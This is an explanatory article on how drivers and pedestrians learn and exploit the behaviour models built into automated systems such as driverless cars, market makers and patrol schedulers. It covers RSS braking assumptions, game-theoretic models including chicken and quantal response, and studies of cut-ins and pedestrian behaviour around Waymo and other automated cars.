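# How people exploit autonomous systems by learning the behaviour model they assume

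## Models of other people's behaviour in automated systems

Automated systems that act among people need to predict what those people will do. A self-driving car, a trading program and a program that schedules patrols each contain a *behaviour model*, a rule or probability distribution for predicting this. A prediction that engineers use as a premise in a design or mathematical proof is a *behavioural assumption*. People who deal with such a system can learn how it responds and what its designers assumed about them. Some use that knowledge to gain at the system's expense, which is called *exploitation*.

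A driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic has to predict what the approaching driver will do, because it must commit to the turn before it knows. A gap may be safe if the driver slows down and unsafe if the driver speeds up. In Waymo's driverless cars, a component called the World Decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users from camera, lidar and radar data and generates candidate paths for the car, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

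A market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, has a similar problem. Suppose its program offers to buy a share at 99 and to sell one at 101, and somebody buys at 101. The market maker is on course to earn its margin if the buyer simply wanted the share, but it has sold too cheaply if the buyer has good news about the company. The program has no data on the buyer's reasons, so how much it raises its prices after a purchase depends on an assumption about who buys and why.

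In the third case, the United States Coast Guard has used a system called PROTECT to schedule its patrols in the port of Boston. The boats cannot be everywhere, so how well a schedule works depends on where an attacker who has watched them would choose to strike.

Designers express predictions of other people's behaviour in one of three forms: a set of permitted behaviours, a perfectly rational opponent, or an opponent who makes mistakes.

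### Permitted behaviour

A set of permitted behaviours contains limits and no probabilities. "The car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s²" is an example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built a whole safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, out of limits like this one. Its simplest rule is the gap that a car must keep from the car in front:

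d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the braking it then guarantees, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst stopping distance. The last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.)

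The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works step by step through time. The rear car starts at a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at a rate of at least b_min once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes the safe gap just long enough for the car to finish this manoeuvre before contact. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe state.

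This is a *conditional guarantee*, a proof that a system is safe if its stated assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source version of RSS, takes its starting values of 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but adds that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². With Intel's other suggested values (a response time of one second and acceleration of 3.5 m/s²), two cars travelling at 50 km/h need a gap of about 41 metres. If the front car can brake at 12 m/s², they need 45, so a car that keeps exactly to the rule could be four metres short in the worst case.

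If the formula assumed that cars ahead could brake without limit, it would treat each one as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not then flow normally. Even 41 metres is well above the 25 metres that Intel gives as customary in German cities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, which would make b_max a convention about what one driver may reasonably expect of another rather than a fact about brakes.

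### Rational opponents

The second form of model assumes a motive instead of limits. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff given what the other side does, and a perfectly rational opponent always plays one. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower observes it and responds. The leader may commit to a random mix, such as sending a patrol boat to one pier on 60% of days. The follower knows the percentages but not where the boat will be on a given day.

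A leader can gain a good deal from commitment, as a small game shows. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays A, which gives it 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is X, which gives the leader 2. If the leader can commit to B, the follower switches to Y and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip between A and B, the follower is indifferent between X and Y, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower happens to pick Y.

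If the follower picks X, though, the leader averages 1.5. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. The leader can remove the tie by playing B 51% of the time, which makes Y strictly better for the follower and still gives the leader an average of 3.49. But the follower then loses only 0.02 by choosing X, and a slightly careless or spiteful follower will often do so. The problem extends beyond this example. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that when the payoffs come from any continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either a single fixed action or a random mix to which the follower has another equally good reply that hurts the leader.

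A *maximin strategy* is the one with the best guaranteed result, whatever the other side does. In the table it is A, which never yields less than 2. The leader needs no behaviour model to play it, but gives up the extra 1.49 that a correct prediction would have brought. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader does not face this trade-off, because the best commitment is also a maximin strategy. Traffic is not zero-sum, and security games often are not either.

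### Quantal response

Real people have limited information, attention and time to compute, and so make errors that a perfect optimiser would not. This is *bounded rationality*, and the standard way to put it into a formula is *quantal response*. A person who faces options with utilities U_1, U_2 and so on chooses option i with probability

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j)

The *rationality parameter* λ ranges from 0, where the person chooses at random, towards infinity, where they always choose the best option. If the utilities of two options differ by 1, the person chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)), which is 50% at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 99.3% at λ = 5. The probability depends only on the product of λ and the utility difference, so a value of λ has no meaning until the units of utility are fixed.

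*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychology experiments in which people compared the strength of two lights or two sounds and erred mostly when the two were close. Economists later used the same curve for individual decisions such as the choice of a route to work. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought it into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do so too. As the noise goes to zero, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. A patrol scheduler typically models only the attacker as noisy and optimises its own choices. *PROTECT*, the paper on the Boston system, describes that system as the first known real-world deployment of a quantal response model.

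The formula is useful to engineers because it predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which is roughly true, and because they can estimate its single parameter from data. It also makes computation easier. The defender's payoff varies smoothly against a quantal attacker, so a program can move towards a good strategy by following the slope. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the payoff jumps whenever the attacker's favourite target changes. Ties also need no special rule, because a quantal attacker is equally likely to choose equally attractive targets.

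That last property matters a lot. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, simulated the defence of computer networks with decoys. The networks contained interchangeable machines that were equally attractive to an attacker, and the favourable tie-breaking convention overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in one game and about seventeen in another. Plans computed against a quantal attacker did better in all 144 scenarios where the defender misjudged the attacker's rationality. The same happens in the small game above. Against a follower with λ = 5, the 51% commitment averages 2.5, while playing B 79% of the time averages 3.1.

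Roboticists call the formula Boltzmann rationality and usually write β for λ. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) reinterprets the parameter as the robot's confidence in its own model. If a pedestrian moves in ways the model explains badly, the robot lowers β and its predictions spread out. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets both the parameter and the person's predicted goal change over time. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits λ to 132 minutes of drone footage from two intersections in Florida. It lets λ vary with the driver's distance from the point where the two paths cross, whereas earlier traffic models had mostly held it constant or let it decay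 over the decision on a preset curve.

One known defect of the formula is that it counts nearly identical options separately. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal ease, it gives each side a probability of one half, but if the modeller lists two nearly identical paths on the right, the probability of going left drops to a third. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a correction that takes the similarity of options into account. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raise a more basic problem in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showing that the general theory can fit any behaviour in any game of the standard kind. Goeree and colleagues answer that this requires errors that are correlated or differently distributed across options, and that the theory makes predictions that can fail when errors are independent and identically distributed, as they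 are in the logit formula. That seems right for a fixed λ, but a designer who refits λ for every new setting makes the theory somewhat harder to test.

Waymo (2026) describes another model of an imperfect human besides quantal response. Its reference driver model simulates how a careful and competent person updates beliefs and picks an evasive manoeuvre, on the theory that driving largely consists of minimising surprise.

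Like the braking rule, a guarantee based on any of these models holds only if people behave as assumed, but it is harder to notice when they don't. One stop at 9 m/s² is enough to disprove the assumption that cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², whereas a quantal response model gives every action some probability, so only a run of observations can show that λ has changed.

### Pushing, feigning and drift

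A behaviour model may be wrong from the start because of bad measurement. A harder problem is a model that fitted its data but later stops being accurate, or that fitted data people had deliberately shaped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that reproduces human reactions to one driving policy may fail for another, because the new policy may do something odd and confuse drivers in a way nobody modelled. Engineers measure how people behave towards a particular system at a particular stage of getting to know it.

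People can *push* an automated system by learning how it responds and acting to trigger the response that suits them. A car that always yields gives other drivers a reason to go first. Pushing need not violate the behavioural assumption. A driver who cuts in because the automated car is sure to brake may stay within every limit in the model, so the proof still holds even though the car loses its place.

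People can also *feign*, which means acting against their immediate interest so that a learning system forms a false model of them. Suppose the leader in the small game plays A while estimating λ from the follower's choices. A perfectly rational follower would always answer X. If the follower instead plays Y 27% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by 0.27 per round, the leader estimates that λ = 1. The best commitment against a follower with λ = 1 is A, so the leader keeps playing it. The follower can then return to always playing X and get 1 in every round, about twice what it would have got under the 51% commitment. The leader gets 2, when it could have had nearly 3.5.

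People's behaviour also drifts as they gain experience, even when they intend nothing by it. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) takes up McKelvey and Palfrey's remark that players should judge payoffs more precisely with experience. If so, λ should rise over time, and any fixed value will become outdated. Compte adds the qualification that in some games greater precision makes everyone's play unstable, which limits how much anyone can learn. If the follower above drifts from λ = 1 to λ = 5 while the leader keeps playing A, the leader earns 2.0, whereas a new plan would earn 3.1.

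Observed behaviour does not always show which of these applies. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 11 people interact with a drone and 20 drive a simulated car beside an automated one, over more than 25 interactions. Existing methods for influencing people, most of which treat a person's way of responding as fixed, worked in the first few encounters but became less effective as participants learned to avoid or ignore the robot. The paper describes a driver who at first slows down when the automated car merges in front but, after several merges, accelerates to pass it or block it. That driver may have worked out that the car will back off, or may only be tired of it merging in front.

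## Why a vehicle that always yields invites people to go first

A driver has to cut in front of an automated car to go ahead of it when it has the right of way, but a pedestrian only has to step off the kerb. Game theorists study such encounters using the game of *chicken*, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

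The table below gives illustrative payoffs for a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk without traffic lights. Each cell lists the car's payoff, then the pedestrian's. The car's payoff represents its passengers' time and, after a collision, what its owner or maker has to pay.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps going | 1, 0 | −1,000, −10,000 |
| Car stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

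In one equilibrium of this game, the car keeps going and the pedestrian waits, and in another the car stops and the pedestrian crosses. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the car keeps going once in 10,001 encounters and the pedestrian crosses once in 1,001. They then collide about once in ten million encounters, but both hold back 99.9% of the time, and neither does better on average than they would by always giving way.

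*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses a similar game, also with three equilibria, and notes that the one most favourable to the car is fragile because the collisions outweigh the time saved if people step out even rarely. In the table, the car does better by keeping going only if the pedestrian crosses less than once in 1,001 encounters.

The order of moves helps to settle which equilibrium to expect. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, let the pedestrian move first and the car respond, and solve the game backwards from the car's choice. In the table, once the pedestrian is on the road, the car gets 0 by stopping and −1,000 by keeping going, so it stops. The pedestrian can foresee this and crosses. (In Michieli and Badia's own version, the answer also depends on the car's speed.)

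People mostly don't walk out in front of human drivers, although this reasoning implies that they would, since an attentive driver would also rather stop than hit someone.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

Pedestrians usually wait for cars, even where they have the right of way, as Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, published online in 2016). They have far more to lose from a collision than drivers do, and the chance that a driver is drunk or distracted is high enough to deter them from going first.

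Millard-Ball assumes that automated cars will remove most of that chance because they will obey traffic rules, scan the road continuously and err on the side of caution, as their makers would face heavy liability for hitting anyone. (Volvo and Google had already said they would accept liability for collisions, according to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's.) The argument also depends on pedestrians knowing this and being able to recognise an automated car. If they do, they no longer have a reason to expect the car to keep going, and crossing becomes their best response. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds, in a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

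An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on small probabilities. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit costs 10,000. If the car fails to stop with probability p, crossing is worth

(1 − p) − 10,000p

which is positive when p is below about 1 in 10,000. If a human driver fails to stop 1 time in 1,000, crossing is worth about −9, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails 1 time in a million, crossing is worth 0.99, so the pedestrian goes. The pedestrian has the same preferences in both cases and is no more reckless in the second.

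Any behaviour model that engineers fit to ordinary traffic can underestimate how often people step out in front of a car that always yields. If the pedestrian follows quantal response with λ = 1, they step out in front of the human driver about once in 8,000 encounters, but in front of the automated car 73% of the time. An engineer who used the frequencies from ordinary traffic in the car's model would predict that almost nobody crosses. Even with the right λ, the prediction fails unless the model also includes what pedestrians believe about the car.

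Millard-Ball notes in a summary of *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that pedestrians still have to leave the car room to brake. A car that responds within one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If people stepping out slows traffic, others can step out closer to oncoming cars, which slows traffic further.

The car loses time in this game, but not safety. Stopping is its maximin strategy, with a guaranteed payoff of 0. A pedestrian who goes first is counting on the car to stop, so the tactic works only as long as the car's safety system does. Any danger falls mainly on pedestrians who get used to automated cars and then misjudge a braking distance or step out in front of a human driver by mistake.

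### Sequential chicken

The car loses more time when more people want to cross. As an illustration, suppose the car needs a five-second gap between people to get through a crossing, and people arrive at random. If an average of r people arrive per second and all of them go first, the car waits (exp(5r) − 5r − 1) / r seconds on average.

| People reaching the crossing | Average wait if everyone goes first | Average wait if half give way |
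|---|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One every second | 142 seconds | 17 seconds |

A car that always yields is barely delayed on a quiet street but hardly moves on a busy one, a failure roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. The busier the street, the more the car benefits if even some people give way.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models how a car might get pedestrians to yield. Its model, *sequential chicken*, treats the encounter as a series of decisions during the approach instead of a single decision at the crosswalk. The paths of the car and the pedestrian are divided into squares leading to the point where they would collide. Each turn, both simultaneously choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). Moving slowly loses time, but both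 suffer a much larger loss if they reach the collision point together.

A program solves the game by working backwards from the final positions, where either someone has passed or the two have collided. It uses the payoffs of those positions to fill in a two-by-two table for the turn before. The table's equilibrium gives the value of the earlier position, which the program then uses in the tables for the turn before that, and so on back to the start.

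When the car and the pedestrian are equally close to the collision point, the equilibrium is mixed, and the probability that each slows down rises towards one half as they approach (Soni and Fox, 2026). Once one has slowed and the other has not, both go fast for the rest of the way, and the one who did not slow passes first. Soni and Fox's paper, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, reports the first test of the model with a real vehicle.

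Fox and colleagues found that if position is the only signal, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. A pedestrian who knows that the car will always give way in the end has no reason to slow down at any point. If the car keeps going even very rarely, the pedestrian has to weigh the risk of a collision against the time saved. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call this a credible threat. They conclude that a car that always yields will never make progress in a series of encounters with pedestrians. They also find that if a collision is worse for the pedestrian than for the car, the pedestrian gives way more often.

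"Never" holds only where people arrive in an almost unbroken stream and all of them push ahead. The model also gives everyone the same preferences, ignores lanes and steering, and does not let either side stop completely, because two players who could both stand still might never finish the game. But these details don't affect the main point, that people have no selfish reason to wait if going first has no downside for them.

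A car can deter pedestrians without injuring them. In the worked example, a 1-in-10 chance of losing 10 deters the pedestrian about as well as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000. Camara and Fox therefore propose that a car could move uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it, and mention horns and jets of water as other possibilities. They acknowledge that engineers have almost never designed a civilian system to harm the public on purpose, and that a court might treat a fatal programmed collision as murder.

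In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked the public about a version of the proposal: whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move might get hurt. The Scottish Law Commission reported that, of the 125 respondents who engaged with the question, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions, with Fox the strongest supporter.

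Several respondents worried about people who are deaf or blind or use a wheelchair. This concern also weakens the game-theoretic case for the proposal, because a threat deters only people who can perceive it and get out of the way. The firm Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately making contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. Edging forward is closer to the more assertive driving that Waymo has since adopted.

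### Why people might wait anyway

In *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, an interview hosted by the company HERE, Millard-Ball calls the model "certainly not a prediction" and says that several outcomes are possible. Millard-Ball does not claim that pedestrians will take over the streets.

Pedestrians may not know which cars are automated. Millard-Ball acknowledges this in the paper, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, and expects the uncertainty to make people wait while automated cars are still spreading. The worked example suggests that this could last a long time. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000 and automated cars 1 time in a million, a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should keep giving way until about 90% of cars are automated. This protection disappears if automated cars have a visible label or a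 distinctive shape, because people can then wait for human drivers and walk out in front of automated cars.

The law can also deter people from stepping in front of a car that always yields. If the fine for crossing illegally is 100 times the benefit of doing so, it deters people once the police catch more than about one offender in 100. Obstructing free passage along a highway is already an offence in Britain. Some respondents to the Law Commissions wanted a specific offence of impeding automated vehicles, with the cars' sensor data as evidence. Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, opposed any new law against crossing the road where one wishes, and a group of rights-of-way managers pointed out that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway. Such a law would also not stop pedestrians from making the car wait at a crosswalk where they have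 the right of way.

The remaining restraint is manners, which may hold people back for a while. But local custom also shows how readily people learn what they can get away with. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* observes that residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that leaves tourists hesitating, because they know how local drivers behave. It is also unclear whether people extend courtesy to machines. *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Bitar, Watling and Romano, cites experiments in which people expected machines to cooperate but were rarely willing to cooperate in return.

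It is not clear that any of this needs preventing. At many crosswalks, the law already gives pedestrians priority, but fear of drivers has kept them from using it. Millard-Ball sees a chance for more walking and cycling, and for streets where children can play. Planners could support this by giving pedestrians more street space and moving passenger drop-offs to the edge of commercial districts, or they could remove crosswalks and fence off the road to keep traffic moving. Arnold (2018), in *Driverless cars on collision course*, describes the same choice and compares the fences to the jaywalking laws introduced a century ago.

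Millard-Ball considers a third outcome, in which people keep driving themselves because human drivers can still intimidate pedestrians. The time that autonomous cars lose by yielding would then reduce safety, because fewer people would use the safer car.

### Punishing repeat offenders

A car can also impose a cost later, in another encounter, by delaying someone instead of threatening to hit them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with drivers. They start from a classic result about repeated games, the folk theorem, which shows that players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. The harshest punishment is usually expensive for the punisher too, and in traffic it might mean a crash. Cooper and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest punishment that is severe enough. They choose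 the car's strategy π to

maximise V_car(π, M(π)) subject to V_driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

Here M(π) is the other driver's best response to π, V_car and V_driver are the resulting average payoffs, and θ is a cap on the driver's payoff during punishment. Without this cap, the solution is an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium.

Their algorithm applies to games in which the players take turns and every sequence of moves leads to a known result. It works backwards from the end of the game, recording the pairs of payoffs that the car could bring about from each position. Where the car moves, it can choose any continuation or randomise between two, so the algorithm adds the lines that connect the recorded pairs. Where the driver moves, the algorithm assumes that the car would punish every other move as harshly as possible, and keeps only the pairs that the driver would still prefer to that punishment. At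 the starting position, it picks the pair with the highest payoff for the car among those that give the driver at most θ. Only this final step differs from an existing algorithm for Stackelberg equilibria.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method in an online game about a one-lane bridge. Participants drove one car and the program drove another from the opposite side. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the automated car backed off the bridge whenever the participant drove onto it. In the other group, it also backed off, but it sounded its horn and punished the participant in the next round by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds, which held their earnings for that round to 2 cents. The car went back to cooperating after a round in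 which the participant respected the right of way.

In the simplified game used to compute the strategy, a driver earned roughly 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second, so bullying gained only about 2 cents, while the punishment cost about 8.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car, which is some evidence that manners restrain people. All 16 in the control group who bullied it did so again, even though only 32% of that group described their own driving as fair. One wrote that since the other car was "completely submissive", they did whatever was in their own interest. In the other group, 14 of the 31 who bullied the car stopped after one attempt (p = 0.0016). The other 17 tried it at least once more, although most participants gave up after a few rounds. The horn may account for part of the effect, since participants had not understood the car's behaviour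 without it. Cooper and colleagues did not test the horn and the punishment separately.

This punishment would be difficult to use on a street. A car that blocks a lane for 18 seconds also delays its own passengers and everyone behind it, though they did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the punishment would interact with a real car's built-in safety rules. They also note that computing it is intractable in general when players move simultaneously or outcomes depend partly on chance, and both are normal in traffic.

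The car would also have to recognise the offender. A company could pool records from its whole fleet, but Camara and Fox note that European data protection law requires consent for tracking individual pedestrians, and that predicting someone's behaviour from their age or gender may breach equality law. Without such records, the deterrent works only if the same car meets the same person again. Participants in the experiment could bully the car in the twentieth round without later consequences, because no round followed. Most people never knowingly meet the same car twice on the road, so bullying it would almost never have later consequences there either.

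## How drivers and pedestrians behave around automated vehicles

Some drivers say they cut in front of Waymo's driverless cars because they expect the cars to brake. Pedestrians have trapped Waymo passengers by standing in front of the car. These accounts show that some people know how the car responds and take advantage of it. They don't show how many people do this, because drivers who cut in without thinking about it, or who keep well clear, have no such experience to report.

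Someone who traps a passenger by blocking the car benefits the longer it stands still, unlike a pedestrian who only wants to cross. Bolder driving does little to help if the person blocking it knows the car will stop before touching them.

Cut-ins are easier to count than obstructions, because automated cars record the traffic around them.

### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps drivers leave when they move into the lane ahead of a Waymo car and ahead of a human driver. The gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the vehicle cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind it, measured when the first vehicle enters the lane. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars. A program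 searched 25,906 recordings from highways and other main roads for vehicles that moved into a lane no more than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
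| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap ahead of the Waymo car was two metres shorter, a difference that would almost never arise by chance in samples of this size (p = 0.00000006). But the effect is modest, since in a random pair with one cut-in of each kind, the gap ahead of the Waymo car is shorter about 57% of the time.

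Drivers cut in ahead of the Waymo car at higher speeds, which might have explained the difference in gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was 7.51 metres for the 291 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 9.25 metres for the 1,007 ahead of human drivers, so speed alone does not account for the difference.

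Gaps under 5 metres are rarer ahead of an automated car, although they should be more common if drivers simply demanded less room from it. Gaps over 10 metres are also rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car brakes so reliably that the tightest gaps don't last. They also acknowledge that the car may create the spaces drivers move into by keeping a long distance from the vehicle in front. If those spaces are about the same size, the gaps behind the vehicles that enter them will be too, whatever the drivers think of automated cars.

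Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter median gap, and both may be true. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they would not risk in front of a human driver because they know the automated car will yield. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that a car that brakes smoothly and reliably needs less room.

The paper cites the larger speed difference as evidence of exploitation, interpreting it as drivers closing in on the Waymo car faster. But it defines this difference as the speed of the vehicle cutting in minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so a positive number means the gap is growing. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the gap was not closing. If vehicles with the median gaps and speed differences held their speeds for two seconds, the gap would be 11.4 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 11.7 metres ahead of the human driver. This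 comparison is rough because the medians come from different cut-ins. A driver who enters a lane faster than the car behind can safely use a shorter gap and doesn't need that car to give way.

The recordings therefore fit recalibration somewhat better than exploitation. They also fit the possibility that drivers never noticed what kind of car was behind them. Alhuraish and colleagues had no data on what drivers intended. They also note that the human-driven vehicles in their comparison were up to 75 metres from the Waymo car and may have been in denser or lighter traffic.

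There are also signs of measurement problems. For the Waymo car, the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. That is impossible by the paper's definitions, because it takes the smallest distance over a period that includes the moment of entry. One of the two may be a distance between the vehicles' centres rather than their bumpers. The median lane change lasted only 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's minimum of 0.5, so some events may not be complete lane changes.

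The recordings are also old. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, when few drivers had much experience with driverless cars. If people have to learn to exploit such a car, newer recordings may show them doing it more often.

A car that followed the RSS braking rule strictly would have to brake hard even for harmless cut-ins. At the median speeds in the table and with Intel's suggested values, the rule requires a gap of about 33 metres between the Waymo car and the vehicle that has just cut in. A car with a gap of 7.6 metres must brake at 4 m/s² after its response time, losing 14 km/h every second. The Waymo car's median slowdown was 2.4 km/h over two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

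Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres when vehicles in the next lane might cut in. That would give the car more time to react, but it would also leave a larger gap for another driver to move into.

### When only the label changes

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) kept a car's driving constant and changed only what participants believed about it. On a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands, one professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius the same way in every run. In six of each participant's ten runs, the Prius had a fake lidar sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. All 18 participants were men, and 12 of them worked in science, technology or engineering.

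At the start of each run, the participant waited in his own car in a parking lot while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. For safety, nobody pulled out. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometre at 60 km/h, until it slowed down, which gave him a reason to overtake.

Participants accepted smaller gaps when the Prius looked automated (p = 0.001). Before the last three runs in which it looked automated, about half of the participants read that the car avoided risks and could accurately predict what other road users would do. This group's smallest acceptable gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds on average, a difference of about 14 metres at 40 km/h. They also pulled back in closer after overtaking, 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius instead of 1.7.

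The other participants read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average gap barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. Participants said they still felt safe because they could see a person in the Prius who could take over. The two groups' average gaps already differed by about two seconds before they read anything, which was more than either group's average changed afterwards, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

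The label made a difference only when the Prius was behind the participant or approaching him, so that its driver had to keep the distance. When the participant followed the Prius and had to keep the distance himself, the label made no significant difference (p = 0.72), although the GPS equipment was too imprecise to detect a small one. Soni and colleagues infer that people expect an automated car to take more responsibility for safety when it is the one that has to react. That is closer to exploitation than anything in the Waymo recordings. But participants did not report trusting the car more when it looked automated, and lowering a hand late is much less risky than pulling out late.

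Soni and colleagues write only of potential exploitation, although Alhuraish and colleagues cite their experiment as confirming that drivers deliberately exploit automated cars. Participants had little chance to learn how the car responded, because it never had to brake for anyone who pulled out. They acted mostly on what they already believed about automated cars, or on what they had just read. Participants who slowed down behind the Prius before overtaking it pulled in closer over successive runs with the automated version (r = −0.51), which hints at learning, but they may have just been getting used to the manoeuvre.

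Soni and colleagues also review earlier studies in which beliefs about automation changed behaviour. In a German simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019), 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to take a gap at an intersection if the other car was automated. Vlakveld and colleagues (2020) found that cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after reading something negative about it. Researchers have not reached a consensus on whether pedestrians and cyclists act differently when they can recognise an automated car.

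### Following an automated car

Several studies have found that drivers keep a shorter *headway*, the time gap to the vehicle in front, when that vehicle is automated. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) reports car-following experiments with an automated Chevy Bolt. According to the review by Soni and colleagues, the nine participants kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the automated car than behind a human driver. Wen and colleagues (2022) also found shorter headways behind Waymo cars in recorded traffic. But one search of Waymo's recordings produced only 274 cases of a human driver following a Waymo car, and researchers have drawn contradictory conclusions from this small sample.

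Drivers may follow automated cars at a shorter headway for reasons other than a different view of automation. In *Beyond behavioural change* (2024), Jiao, Li and colleagues used recordings from Lyft's automated cars to test three such explanations. First, the recordings may show drivers following automated cars and human-driven cars in different traffic conditions. Second, automated cars may vary their speed less than human drivers do, and a driver can safely stay closer to any car that keeps a steady speed. Third, automated cars may differ from human drivers in other aspects of driving style. All three contributed to the shorter headways.

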